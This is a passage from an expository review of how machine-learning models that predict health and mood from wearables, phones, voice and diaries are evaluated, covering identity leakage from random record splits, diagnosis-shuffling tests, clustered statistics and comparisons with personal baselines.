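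Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearables, and found that 28 (45%) had split their records at random. Those 28 studies reported a median error of 5.6%, compared with 13.0% for the studies that held out people. The studies differed in their tasks and data, so the split may not explain the whole difference. Other researchers cited the two groups about equally often.

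The practice has continued. Sharma, Janakiraman and Chen (2026), in *Machine Learning Frameworks for Wearable-Based Stress Modeling in Naturalistic Settings*, found that 13 of 28 studies (46%) did not explicitly address the problem of having the same participants in training and test data. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, identified such overlap in 41 of 95 studies that used EEG (electrical recordings of brain activity) to diagnose schizophrenia. Six papers had tried both splits on the same data, which allows a fairer comparison than medians across different studies. Their average accuracy fell from 99% to 88% when the people in the test data were kept out of the training data. Racz and Csukly also tested a newer model, a large network pretrained on many EEG recordings, and the same change lowered its accuracy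 by an average of 22.5 points across three datasets.

### Little's objection and the replies

Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, who reviewed the 2017 paper by Saeb and colleagues, published their comments with a reply from Saeb and colleagues in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). Little accepted that models can exploit people's identities but denied that holding out people solves the problem.

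He treated the records as independent draws from a mixture in which each person is a cluster with their own distribution. Splitting the records at random leaves the same mixture in the training and test sets, as the standard theory of such tests requires. Holding out a person removes a whole cluster from training and tests the model on that cluster alone. The two sets then have different distributions, so the test doesn't give a consistent estimate of the error. He illustrated this with voice recordings from his earlier work, which Parkinson's patients had made at home. For the measurement he plotted, every patient's distribution differed significantly from everyone else's, but successive recordings from the same patient were almost uncorrelated.

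Little argued that a model may underfit, or miss part of the pattern, if the training data contain nobody like the held-out person. The gap between the tests could then arise because the cross-sectional test underestimates accuracy, rather than because the random record split overestimates it. He also argued that researchers should fix the confound itself. For example, if all the healthy volunteers are younger than the patients, a model can pass a cross-sectional test by detecting age.

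Varoquaux agreed that changing the split can measure a confound but not remove it. However, he thought the intended use of a clinical tool should determine the split. He recommended a cross-sectional test for new patients, a prospective test for known patients, and a test on whole sites left out of training for tools meant for other hospitals. He also warned against testing on one case at a time, because error estimates from such small test sets are unreliable.

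In their reply, Saeb and his co-authors argued that if a study recruits people at random from the target population, a held-out participant is effectively the same as the next patient. They wrote that a random record split would let one diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses, and that they would like to short the stocks of any start-ups that came from using such splits for diagnosis. They conceded that even a cross-sectional test becomes too optimistic if developers keep adjusting a model after seeing its results on the held-out people.

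Little's mathematics is sound for new records from the same people. His mixture has a fixed set of clusters, which would suit an app whose users had all taken part in the study. But a clinic's next patient is a new cluster, so a test of a diagnostic tool ought to reproduce the mismatch that he wanted to avoid. *A wearable electrical hemodynamic imaging ring* (2026), which describes a blood-pressure monitor, makes the general point that whether a split counts as leakage depends on what the researchers claim from the result.

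A weaker version of his point about underfitting is right. The fall in error from 27% to 7% in the activity data shows how much a model can improve with data from more people. A cross-sectional test in a small study therefore underestimates the accuracy developers could achieve with more participants, but gives a roughly correct estimate for their current model. The age example remains fully valid, because holding out people removes identity leakage but not other confounds.

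None of the three commentaries recommends a random record split for monitoring a known patient. Saeb and his co-authors pointed out that such a split would use knowledge of the patient's future to detect the disease. A prospective test avoids this.

Wilimitis and Walsh (2023), in *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, suggest that record-wise splits might suit diagnosis at a given clinical visit and that subject-wise splits suit prognosis. This is nearly the reverse of what Saeb and colleagues recommend. The choice of split depends less on whether the task is called diagnosis or prognosis than on whether the model will already have seen labelled records from the person it is assessing.

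### Shuffling diagnoses between people

Identity leakage and underfitting would both make a model do worse on new people, so the gap between the two tests cannot show which is responsible. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, devised a test that measures identity leakage directly:

1. Split the records at random into a training half and a test half.
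2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people. Each person gets one diagnosis for all their records, but it is now arbitrary.
3. Train the model on the shuffled diagnoses, and calculate its AUC on the test half using the same shuffled diagnoses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (1,000 in the paper).

Shuffling breaks the link between the measurements and the disease but keeps their link to the person. If the AUCs are still centred well above 0.5, the model must be recognising people. If the AUC for the real diagnoses is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, the model has also learned something about the disease. In the four-walker example, one shuffle might label the two fastest people as patients. The model would still score 100%, as it would after any other shuffle, so its 100% on the real diagnoses is no evidence that it can detect Parkinson's disease.

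Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. Their smallest sample had 11 men with the disease and 11 without it, matched by age, who each contributed at least 100 records. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, reports that a model using voice recordings had an AUC of 0.952, which alone would suggest an excellent diagnostic test. The median AUC after shuffling the diagnoses was 0.954, and 58% of shuffles did at least as well as the real diagnoses. The model could tell the 22 men apart, perhaps partly by background noise or how they held their phones, but there was no sign that it had learned anything about the disease.

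The results were better for a screen-tapping task. Shuffling the diagnoses again gave high AUCs, but only 1.4% of shuffles matched the AUC for the real diagnoses, so the model had learned something about Parkinson's disease as well as about identity. The evidence was weaker when the researchers tested the model on people who were not in the training data (p = 0.055), and became stronger in larger samples of up to 290 people. This supports Little's concern about underfitting in small studies, but underfitting cannot explain why a model scored 0.95 on shuffled diagnoses.

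The 2017 version also simulated Little's mixture model. Each person's records varied independently around that person's own average, and the disease had no effect on the records. The AUC was still 0.89 when records were split at random. Identity leakage can therefore occur even when records are independent within a person, a condition Little had emphasised.

The method moves each person's label to someone else, so each person must have only one. It does not apply directly to activities, daily moods or changing symptoms, where a person has several labels. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest that more restricted shuffles might work there, but leave this to future research. The comparison with the real diagnoses also cannot separate disease from age or other confounds, so they first matched the men by age.

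### Parkinson's recordings from new people

*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (Datta and Miranda Soberanis, 2026) compares the two splits on two widely used sets of voice recordings. One has 195 recordings from 32 people, 24 of them with Parkinson's disease. When the researchers held out people and changed nothing else, the pooled AUC fell from 0.892 to 0.693. The recordings therefore contain some information about the disease, but much less than a random record split suggests.

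Earlier papers had reported accuracies of up to 100% on this dataset, and *Detecting Parkinson's disease from sustained phonation and speech signals* criticises several of them for not saying whether they tested on people left out of training. *Stacked Ensemble Learning for Classification of Parkinson's Disease Using Telemonitoring Vocal Features* did test this way and reached 84.7%. For comparison, always answering "Parkinson's" would be right for 75% of the people.

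The other dataset, which Little had used for his illustration, contains about 140 recordings from each of 42 patients. The model has to predict a clinical score for the severity of their symptoms. R² fell from 0.105 to −0.037 when Datta and Miranda Soberanis held out whole patients, so for a new patient the model was no better than a population baseline. That baseline was off by 8.91 points on average. *Adaptive regression model for Parkinson's disease diagnosis from speech signals* reports an average error of 9.12 points on held-out patients in the same dataset.

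The same paper found a lower error when it tested on individual recordings without holding out patients, and it describes its model as excelling at monitoring patients over time. A personal baseline would also do well on patients in its training data, so supporting the monitoring claim requires comparing the model with such a baseline on later recordings.

### Counting people instead of records

Holding out people prevents identity leakage, but researchers can still overstate how strong their evidence is. A study with 40 participants and 760 weeks of sensor data has only 40 diagnoses to predict. If a model happens to get one person right, it will probably get most of that person's weeks right, and a statistical test that treats the weeks as independent will count this one success many times.

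Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, measured the consequences with simulated data in which the diagnosis had no relation to the sensor measurements. Each person contributed between 8 and 30 records, and every analysis tested the model on people left out of training. A sound test at the usual 5% level should report an effect in about 5% of such datasets. The table shows how often four methods reported one. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data.

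| False positives when no effect exists | 20 people | 40 people | 80 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test treating records as independent | 70.0% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Bootstrap that resamples records | 67.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Bootstrap that resamples people | 15.0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Shuffling diagnoses between people | 10.0% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

Each percentage comes from only 40 to 60 simulated datasets, so the order of the methods is more reliable than the exact values.

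A formula from survey statistics explains most of the problem. If each person contributes m records and differences between people account for a share ρ of the variance, the variance of an average over all records is about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent records. In Alve's simulation, m is about 19 and ρ about 0.74, so this factor is about 14 and the 760 records from 40 people are equivalent to about 53 independent ones. Error bars that ignore this are almost four times too narrow, which alone would produce false positives about 60% of the time. Recruiting more people doesn't lower this rate, because the factor depends on the number of records per person.

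The method that worked best resembles the one by Chaibub Neto and colleagues but has a different purpose. Alve always tests on people held out of training, which rules out identity leakage, and shuffles the diagnoses to check whether the result is better than the same analysis would find by chance. The whole analysis, including the choice of model, has to be rerun after each shuffle. When Alve tried eight candidate models on data with no effect and shuffled the diagnoses only for the chosen model, 24% of results were false positives. Repeating the choice among the eight after every shuffle reduced this to 4%.

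Alve then tested two real datasets. One of them, Depresjon, contains wrist-movement data from 23 people with depression and 32 without it, which Alve divided into 788 seven-day records. The AUC was 0.830 when Alve pooled the records and 0.928 when Alve averaged each participant's predictions first. Averaging removes much of the week-to-week noise, so in this case the pooled score understated how well the model could distinguish people with depression from people without it. None of 201 shuffles reached 0.928 (p = 0.005).

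Little's warning about confounds also applies here. Five of the patients were in hospital, where ward routine could have affected their movements. Without them the AUC was almost the same, at 0.927. The patients had also worn the device for fewer days than the other participants, and matching participants on days worn reduced the AUC to 0.890. Alve did not test this figure by shuffling.

The other dataset, StudentLife, contains phone data collected from college students over a term. Only 7 of the 38 students in the analysis had depression scores above the cut-off, and the model identified one of them. Its AUC was 0.636 (95% interval 0.388 to 0.858), and 9 of 57 shuffles gave an AUC at least as high (p = 0.17). With so few positive cases, the result is inconclusive about whether the phone data could identify depressed students. The shuffled AUCs varied so much that the model would have needed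 an AUC of about 0.73 to reach significance, and dividing the students into folds in six different ways gave AUCs from roughly 0.62 to 0.82. Alve describes the result as a failure to find an effect and not as an inconclusive test, because 57 shuffles were enough to produce a p-value as low as 0.017. But the number of shuffles determines only how finely one can measure the p-value, and the chance of detecting a real effect depends mainly on the number of students.

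Even the strong result for Depresjon concerns only differences between people. Each participant has a single diagnosis, so the between-person share of the outcome is 1, and the within-person term in the formula for the pooled correlation is zero. A personal baseline that repeated each participant's known diagnosis would always be right. The model's scores might fall as a patient recovers, but nobody can test this with a label that never changes. That requires an outcome that varies within a person, such as Parkinsonian gait measured again after some years, or the stress ratings from StudentLife participants, which allow a comparison with personal baselines.

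## PTSD symptoms from daily video diaries: one model under three tests

PTSD symptoms vary from day to day, so daily symptom scores let researchers measure both how well a model tells people apart and how well it tracks changes in each person's symptoms. Ganesan and colleagues did this with video diaries from 238 responders to the World Trade Center attacks. Participants recorded a video and rated their symptoms each day for up to 90 days. Speech recognition software turned the videos into 17,051 transcripts, about 72 per person.

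The symptom score runs from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely) and is the average of eight questionnaire items. Ringwald, Feltman and colleagues (2025), in *Day-to-day dynamics of facial emotion expressions in posttraumatic stress disorder*, describe how the project recruited people. Responders could take part if they had elevated PTSD symptoms at their latest clinic visit and no cognitive impairment. (The age, sex and ethnicity figures that Ganesan and colleagues give for their 238 participants are identical to those for the 112 people in this earlier study, down to an average age of 59.87. They probably describe the smaller group.)

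In each video, participants answered 13 prompts, such as what the worst part of their day was and when they felt most sad. Three of the prompts, about disturbing memories, avoiding things and feeling on guard, overlap closely with the questionnaire. The transcripts therefore contain answers to some of the questions that produced the score, which should make the score easier to predict than it would be from ordinary conversation.

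The researchers ran each transcript, averaging about 650 words, through RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model that represents a text as 1,024 numbers. They then used ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps its coefficients small to limit overfitting, to predict the day's symptom score from those numbers. They did not give the model names or earlier ratings.

### Twenty people, split three ways

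For their first experiment, Ganesan and colleagues chose 20 participants spread evenly across the sample's range of average severity. They split these participants' records in three ways, each with 1,008 for training and 421 for testing, and compared the model with the population baseline. The errors below are mean absolute errors in points on the five-point scale.

| Test | Model | Population baseline | Model relative to baseline |
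|---|---|---|---|
| Random record split | 0.520 | 0.660 | 21% lower |
| Cross-sectional (new people) | 0.757 | 0.619 | 22% higher |
| Prospective (later days) | 0.455 | 0.598 | 24% lower |

For a new patient, the method's predictions of symptom severity were worse than predictions that ignored the diary. A developer who saw only the first row would miss this and conclude that diaries show how severe someone's symptoms are.

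Ganesan and colleagues also treat the gap between 0.520 and 0.455 as a sign that the random record split gives the wrong answer. That gap is less informative, because ratings in the prospective test varied less (a standard deviation of 0.72, against 0.84 under the random split), which makes them easier for any method to predict. Relative to the baseline, the two results are nearly the same. Performance depended on whether the model had already seen the person, which was true in both tests, and these figures show no sign that training on later days made the random split look better.

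The model may have failed on new people because it trained on only 14 people in that test, with about 72 records each. If one of them had severe symptoms and talked about the same back injury every evening, the regression would have had about 72 records linking that injury to high scores, all from one person. That link may add error when a new speaker mentions a back injury. Ganesan and colleagues note that the ridge penalty works on individual records and does not stop the model from fitting individual people.

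The model did worse than the baseline, with p < 0.001 on a paired t-test. If the pairs are the 421 test records, as seems likely, the test treats 421 records from six people as independent. Alve's simulations showed that this mistake easily produces significant results. The model may really do worse for these six people, but the p-value is little evidence that it would do worse for others.

### Separate scores for people and days

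In a second experiment, the researchers trained one model on data from roughly the first 60 days of some participants and kept it fixed. They then ran the cross-sectional, prospective and combined tests on this model and calculated pooled, between-person and within-person scores for each test.

| Test | Score | Pooled | Between people | Within people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-sectional | Correlation | 0.295 | 0.450 | 0.285 |
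| | Absolute error | 0.656 | 0.524 | 0.654 |
| Prospective | Correlation | 0.655 | 0.962 | 0.297 |
| | Absolute error | 0.434 | 0.230 | 0.426 |
| Combined | Correlation | 0.314 | 0.468 | 0.214 |
| | Absolute error | 0.571 | 0.409 | 0.578 |

Ganesan and colleagues conclude that in all three tests the model was better at telling people apart than at following change within each person, and they cite both the errors and the correlations. Only the correlations can support this conclusion, because under the paper's definitions the between-person error can never exceed the within-person error.

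The errors are also hard to compare across tests. The combined test has a lower error than the cross-sectional test, even though the people are the same and the model tracked their changes less well. One likely reason is that ratings varied less on later days, as they did in the first experiment. A baseline for each test would show whether this is so, but the paper gives none for the second experiment.

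### What the model learned about familiar people

In the prospective test, the model had mainly learned how severe each participant's symptoms usually were. Across participants, its average predictions correlated at 0.962 with average ratings, but its correlation with changes in a person's ratings over time was only 0.297 on average. The pooled correlation of 0.655 therefore makes the model look better suited to monitoring patients than it is.

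The model could recognise speakers without their names because people's diaries are easy to tell apart. Speakers keep mentioning the same relatives, ailments and routines, and they keep their habits of speech. Training also favoured this, because the regression minimised pooled squared error, and recognising a speaker and predicting their usual score was an effective way to reduce it. When the model was tested on new speakers, the between-person correlation fell to 0.450. If the model had relied mostly on words that indicate severity in anyone, the correlation should have fallen much less.

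A model can legitimately recognise a patient in a prospective test, but a personal baseline can predict each patient's usual symptom level without any diary. Ganesan and colleagues compare their model only with the population baseline, so their results don't show whether the diaries improve on a personal baseline.

The formula for the pooled correlation gives an idea of how the missing comparison would have turned out. The paper does not report a, the between-person share of the variance in the ratings, but the three correlations limit what it can be. However much the model's predictions vary between and within people, the pooled correlation cannot exceed

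√(a × 0.962² + (1 − a) × 0.297²)

and this reaches 0.655 only if a is at least 0.41. (The limit follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It is approximate here because 0.297 is an average of individual correlations.)

A personal baseline's pooled correlation is √a times its between-person correlation, where a is the between-person share of the variance. If people's averages from the first 60 days correlate with their later averages as strongly as the model's predictions did (0.962), the personal baseline beats the model whenever a is above 0.46. *Implications for optimizing treatment timing*, a study that collected several ratings a day, reports between-person shares of 60% to 68% for four groups of symptoms in people with PTSD. At those shares, the personal baseline would score 0.75 to 0.79, so an average of each person's old ratings would probably have had a higher pooled correlation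 than the model, even though the model had a month's worth of new diaries.

*Exploring Daily Emotional Well-Being through Personalized Data Analysis* (Rodríguez Rodríguez, 2026), a small student project, analysed 220 daily happiness ratings from 38 students on a scale from 1 to 4. Predicting the overall mean gave an average error of 0.71. A regression on sleep, phone use, stress and social contact did about as well, although it could use only 65 of the ratings. Predicting each student's own mean reduced the error to 0.53, but that figure is too low because each mean included the rating being predicted. Seventeen students had fewer than three ratings, and anyone with a single rating contributed an error of zero.

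### How well the model followed change

A personal baseline could not have produced the within-person correlation of 0.297. With that correlation, the predictions accounted for about 9% of the variance in a typical person's daily departures from their average. If ratings and predictions are both roughly normal, a prediction that a patient is doing worse than usual today would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is hardly accurate enough for a clinician to act on a single day's prediction.

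Noise in the ratings explains little of this weakness. Ringwald and colleagues report a within-person reliability of 0.84 for the eight-item score, which is the kind of reliability the attenuation formula needs. The correction raises the correlation only from 0.297 to 0.32, and a perfect model could have reached 0.92. But the reliability figure measures whether the eight answers rise and fall together, so it misses noise that affects all of them at once, such as a participant rushing through the questionnaire one evening.

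Some participants may have had almost no change to predict. The 20-person group was limited to people whose scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.01 over the whole study and in both its earlier and later parts. Someone who rated one item a single point higher on one day in each part would qualify. Chance correlations from such people get full weight in the average, so the model's average correlation for people with changing symptoms may be somewhat higher than 0.297.

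The links between behaviour and symptoms may also differ from person to person. Ringwald and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of their 112 participants, using facial expressions that software had measured in the diary videos. In 17% of participants, every link they found was between worse symptoms and greater expressiveness, and in 22% every link was between worse symptoms and less expressiveness. Another 44% had links in both directions. A regression with one set of coefficients for everybody can't represent opposite patterns, so if language varies in the same way, the shared model will track symptoms in some people and mispredict them in others. Ganesan and colleagues report the average of the individual correlations, 0.297, but not their spread. Most participants could have correlations near that average, or a few could have high correlations while many are near zero.

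The result also comes from one simple method. RoBERTa-large is old, and a single list of numbers representing 650 words on 13 topics may obscure one sentence about a flashback. Ganesan and colleagues chose simple models to study evaluation, so the diaries may contain more information about daily change than this model extracted.

### Six new people

The between-person correlation of 0.450 in the second experiment was almost certainly calculated from only six pairs of averages, although the main text describes 238 participants and lists 48 held-out people. According to the appendix, the second experiment used the same 20 people as the first, which held out 30% of them, or six people. The appendix gives a slightly earlier cut-off day for the second experiment but mentions no change in the number of people held out.

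The standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation r from n pairs is to convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), and then to convert the ends of the interval back. With six people the standard error is 0.58, and the 95% interval for 0.450 runs from −0.57 to 0.92. With 48 people it would have been 0.19 to 0.65. The combined test used the same six people, and its between-person correlation of 0.468 has an interval from −0.55 to 0.93.

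An illustration in the paper shows how fragile the figure is. It plots three of the held-out people, who make up half of the test set. The model's predictions rose and fell with each person's ratings, but it ranked the three people's averages in the wrong direction. The paper uses the illustration to show that pooling can hide such a pattern.

The within-person correlation for new people is more precise because each person contributed about 48 days. If all six people had the same true correlation and their days were independent, the interval around 0.285 would be about 0.18 to 0.39. People surely differ, so the real interval is wider. Even so, this experiment gives better evidence that the model could follow changes in new people than that it could tell them apart, although the two point estimates suggest the opposite.

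The main finding about familiar people holds despite the small sample. The prospective test covered about 14 people, which gives an interval of 0.88 to 0.99 for the 0.962 result. The drop from 0.962 to 0.450 on new people is also larger than chance would usually produce (p ≈ 0.02 on the same approximation).

### Longer histories and all 238 people

The rest of the study used the full sample, with 190 people for training and 48 held out, and a cut-off at day 60. The models also had a different task, forecasting the next day's symptom score from diaries up to the current day.

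Ganesan and colleagues tested the models with all 1,024 numbers from each diary and with compressed versions of 8 to 512 numbers. They gave the models between 1 and 32 days of diaries and compared three ways of using those days. The first averages the diaries into a single list of numbers. The second, an autoregressive model, gives every past day its own coefficients, so yesterday's diary can count differently from last week's. The third, a small transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models), can change how much weight each day gets depending on what the diaries contain.

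| | Cross-sectional | Prospective | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 48 | 190 | 48 |
| Records tested | 2,290 | 4,541 | 1,147 |
| Best size per diary | 64 to 128 | about 512 | 64 to 128 |
| Error of the autoregressive model as history grows | keeps falling | falls, then levels off | falls, then rises |
| Best way to use the history | autoregressive | transformer | average |

All the models that used a single day's diary beat the population baseline, including on new people. In the first experiment, the model that lost to the baseline on new people had trained on 14 people, and with 190 the problem disappeared. The tasks differ, so the number of people may not be the only reason, but Saeb and colleagues saw a similar improvement when they trained their activity model on more people. The first experiment still shows that a random record split can hide a failure, but it doesn't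 show that diaries are useless for new patients.

The best length for the list of numbers representing each diary depended on whether the training data included the people being tested. A longer list preserves more of what makes each speaker distinctive, which helps identify participants from the training data but is useless or harmful with new people. A shorter list keeps mainly the broad differences that many speakers share.

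The same reasoning helps explain why the simplest use of the history did best in the combined test. With 128 numbers per diary, a model that averages the past 32 days has 128 coefficients to learn, while the autoregressive model has 4,096. The transformer can fit even more patterns, including sequences of topics that happen to predict symptoms in the training group. In the combined test both the people and the period are new, so patterns specific to the training group or period are likely to fail. Ganesan and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a coarser summary is safer when the test is hardest.

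Averaging 32 days of diaries also makes a model's predictions for a person barely change from one day to the next, because each new day replaces only one thirty-second of the input. The paper does not discuss this side effect. The model estimates a person's overall symptom level but captures little daily change. It can still have the lowest error if the daily changes predicted by other models are wrong often enough.

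The gains from longer histories don't show that the models got better at following change. The paper compares these models mainly by absolute error, and its within-person error includes errors in people's levels. A month of diaries gives a better estimate of someone's level than a single diary, and that alone would reduce both the between-person and the within-person error. Ganesan and colleagues attribute the transformer's success with familiar people to predictive interactions between days. But several diaries also make a speaker easier to recognise, and a flexible model may be better at recognising speakers. Comparing the models by centred error or within-person correlation would help separate the two explanations.

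The current day's rating is also a natural baseline for a forecast. In *Implications for optimizing treatment timing*, ratings four hours apart had an autocorrelation of 0.29 to 0.43 in people with PTSD. These figures must describe departures from people's usual levels, because raw ratings with such large between-person shares would correlate at 0.6 or more. A patient who is worse than usual now therefore tends to be worse than usual a few hours later. If some of that departure lasts until the next day, a forecast based on the latest rating could be about as accurate as one based on diaries.

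The rankings are tentative. Ganesan and colleagues tried dozens of combinations of settings and chose the best by their test results, which favours settings that did well by chance. In the cross-sectional test, the autoregressive model had a slightly lower absolute error than the transformer but a slightly higher percentage error. The researchers say that the best sizes and history lengths may not carry over to other datasets.

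### Moods and traits in short texts

Whether a language model can track changes within a person also depends on what it predicts. *Systematic Evaluation of Auto-Encoding and Large Language Model Representations* (Singh, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 language models on 10,108 short texts by 120 American service workers. An app asked participants three times a day to describe how they were feeling in two or three sentences, during six two-week periods over two years. They also rated their mood, stress, drinking and craving for alcohol, and filled in longer questionnaires at the start of each period.

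Singh and colleagues grouped the variables by how stable they were over time, into states such as mood, dispositions such as general stress, and traits such as personality. They report that models predict the more stable variables better, though the trend is weak for some models. HaRT, which takes an author's earlier texts into account, had average correlations of 0.34 for states, 0.39 for dispositions and 0.44 for traits, while DeBERTa-large had 0.39, 0.39 and 0.41.

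The groups also contain different variables, and what the texts are about seems to matter more than how stable a variable is. Valence, or how pleasant people felt at the moment, was one of the least stable variables but the easiest momentary rating to predict, with a correlation of up to 0.65. Openness to experience is a fairly stable personality trait, but no model predicted it from two weeks of texts with a correlation above 0.19. People asked to write about their current feelings reveal a lot about their valence and very little about their openness.

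Singh and colleagues do not report within-person scores, but they do report each variable's intraclass correlation, which is close to the between-person share of its variance (a). Predicting everyone's true average would give a pooled correlation of √a, so a higher correlation is possible only if the predictions also track changes within people.

| Momentary rating | Between-person share (a) | Score for predicting true averages (√a) | Best score using text representations |
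|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Valence | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Number of drinks | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Craving for alcohol | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Stress | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

For valence and arousal, the best model scored higher than predicting each person's true average would, so it must have tracked changes within people. By the limit used above for the PTSD diaries, its within-person correlation was at least about 0.4 for valence and 0.2 for arousal. For the other three ratings, including stress, the pooled score could come entirely from telling people apart, even though the stress result looks much stronger than the arousal result.

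The figure is higher for valence than for PTSD symptoms. This makes sense because participants wrote about their feelings at the moment they rated them, while a PTSD diary covers a whole day and many topics.

Identity leakage may be a concern in this study because the main text describes ten-fold cross-validation with balanced outcomes but doesn't mention keeping each person's texts in the same fold. The low scores for age somewhat reduce this concern. Age hardly changes over two years, so a model that recognised the writers could have predicted it almost perfectly from two weeks of texts, but the models that used text representations had correlations of only 0.23 to 0.43. Leakage also wouldn't explain the valence result, since recognising people can't raise a model's score above the one obtained from their true averages.

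Singh and colleagues also averaged the texts and ratings over longer periods. For DeBERTa-large, the correlation for valence rose from 0.65 for single texts to 0.78 for two-week averages. For arousal, it stayed at 0.40, then fell to 0.31 when they averaged each person's whole record. Averaging cancels momentary changes along with noise, and the between-person share of the variance in valence rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The 0.78 therefore measures how well the model identifies people who generally felt better over two weeks. Using it as the model's accuracy for one person on one afternoon would be an ecological fallacy.

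## Stress and happiness from phone location: comparison with each person's own average

Phones record calls, app use and location automatically, so researchers have long hoped that these logs could replace daily mood questionnaires. In an early success, *MoodScope*, LiKamWa, Liu and colleagues (2013) reported that they could infer a user's daily mood with 93% accuracy after two months of training on that user's own data.

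Their participants were 32 iPhone users aged 18 to 29, most of them students, in China and the United States. Four times a day, they rated how pleased and how active they felt on five-point scales. For each person, the researchers fitted a linear regression to 60 daily averages and counted a prediction as correct if it was within half a point of that day's average.

Half a point is a lenient margin, because most people's mood changed little from day to day. Predicting a user's own average every day was correct 73% of the time for pleasure and 74% for activeness. A single model for everyone, tested on users left out of training, did worse, at 66% and 67%. LiKamWa and colleagues reported this personal baseline, and their personalised models beat it by about 20 percentage points.

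However, the test was probably too easy. The regression could draw on 128 inputs to explain 60 days, and it used 16 on average. The researchers added inputs one at a time until any further input would have increased the error. In linear regression, an extra input never increases the error on the days used for fitting, so this rule makes sense only if they measured the error on held-out days. In that case, each held-out day helped choose the inputs used to predict it. Even if all 128 inputs were unrelated noise, the best one would typically have a correlation of about 0.36 with mood over 60 days.

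### A failed replication

In *Mobile Phone-Based Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessment of Day-to-Day Mood*, Asselbergs, Ruwaard and colleagues (2016) tried to repeat the result. Of the 33 Dutch students who started the six-week study, 27 provided enough data. The researchers again fitted a separate regression for each person, using at most eight of 53 possible inputs. They compared it with the person's average and with a "history" model that used only the previous two days' mood.

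| Predictions within half a point | Mood (1 to 10) | Pleasantness (−2 to 2) | Arousal (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised phone model | 57% | 76% | 54% |
| Person's average | 62% | 85% | 63% |
| Previous two days' mood | 64% | 83% | 63% |

A second way of choosing inputs gave nearly the same results, and both versions of the model were significantly worse than the two simple predictions. The phone model and the person's average both appear most accurate for pleasantness because pleasantness varied least.

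The method in the table shows how much the choice of inputs can distort a test. It started from the person's average and added an input only if doing so reduced the error on held-out days, so it could never do worse than the average during selection. On days not used to choose inputs, its mean squared error for mood was 0.67, compared with 0.41 for the average. Testing MoodScope the same way might have removed much of its advantage.

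Asselbergs and colleagues also blamed overfitting, though they noted that their study was shorter, had no location or email data, and excluded people with severe depressive symptoms. They also ran a prospective test, predicting each day from earlier days only. The phone models again predicted less accurately than the person's own average, and the gap narrowed significantly with more training days in only 3 of 12 comparisons.

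### Location data from two universities

*Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (DeMasi, Kording and Recht, 2017) compared models with both kinds of baseline on two public datasets. In StudentLife, students rated their stress on a five-point scale. In Friends and Family, people connected to another American university rated happiness on a nine-point scale and stress on a seven-point scale. DeMasi and colleagues kept participants who had at least 30 days with both a rating and 35 or more location readings. This left 15 of 48 students in StudentLife and 31 of 116 people in Friends and Family.

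From each day's readings, they calculated about 15 measures of movement, including the time spent moving, at home and at work, the number of places visited, the size of the area covered, and how closely the day matched the person's routine. They then predicted whether the person was stressed or happy that day, and the exact level of stress or happiness. For the yes-or-no predictions, they tried logistic regression, support vector machines (which look for a boundary between two classes) and random forests. For the level, they tried two types of linear regression that keep coefficients small.

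They trained these methods on each person's days separately and on everyone's days together, and tested them by leaving out one day at a time. The table shows the personal models with the lowest error. For the yes-or-no questions, the personal baseline is the person's most frequent state. For the levels, it is the person's average, and errors are root mean squared errors in scale points.

| Outcome | Personal baseline error | Personal model error | Baseline minus model | p |
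|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed or not (StudentLife) | 29.19% | 29.09% | 0.10 | .481 |
| Happy or not (Friends and Family) | 16.51% | 18.67% | −2.17 | .967 |
| Stressed or not (Friends and Family) | 25.17% | 23.35% | 1.82 | .240 |
| Stress level (StudentLife) | 0.75 | 0.78 | −0.03 | .988 |
| Happiness level (Friends and Family) | 0.81 | 0.83 | −0.02 | .999 |
| Stress level (Friends and Family) | 1.10 | 1.13 | −0.03 | 1.000 |

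No model was significantly better than the personal baseline, even though the researchers had picked the best method for each task. The paper plots the population baseline's errors without listing them, but describes the personal models as much better than that baseline. A reader who saw only that comparison would conclude that stress and happiness can be predicted from location.

The regression models for exact levels probably learned little beyond each person's average. Their errors are slightly larger than the baseline's, probably because the baseline's average included the day being predicted, whereas the models were fitted without that day. Leaving the day out of the average multiplies the baseline's error by n/(n − 1), where n is the person's number of days. With 30 days, the three baseline errors become 0.78, 0.84 and 1.14, almost the same as the models' errors.

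DeMasi and colleagues also state that personal averages can explain over 80% of the variance of some mood measures, which happens when over 80% of the variance lies between people. They don't name the measures, but judging from the errors in the table, the claim is most likely about happiness. If at most 20% of the variance lies within people, the standard deviation of all ratings must be at least 1/√0.2, or 2.24, times the personal baseline's error. For happiness, that minimum is 1.8 points, which is plausible on a nine-point scale. For stress, it is 1.7 points on the five-point scale and 2.5 on the seven-point scale, which would require most people to rate their stress near one end of the scale or the other.

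### User lift

DeMasi and colleagues propose that researchers report the user lift, calculated separately for each person:

user lift = error of the personal baseline − error of the model

A positive value means the model is better than assuming the person is in their usual state. Suppose two people each report whether they were stressed every day for 40 days. "Relaxed" is the more common answer overall, so the population baseline predicts it every day.

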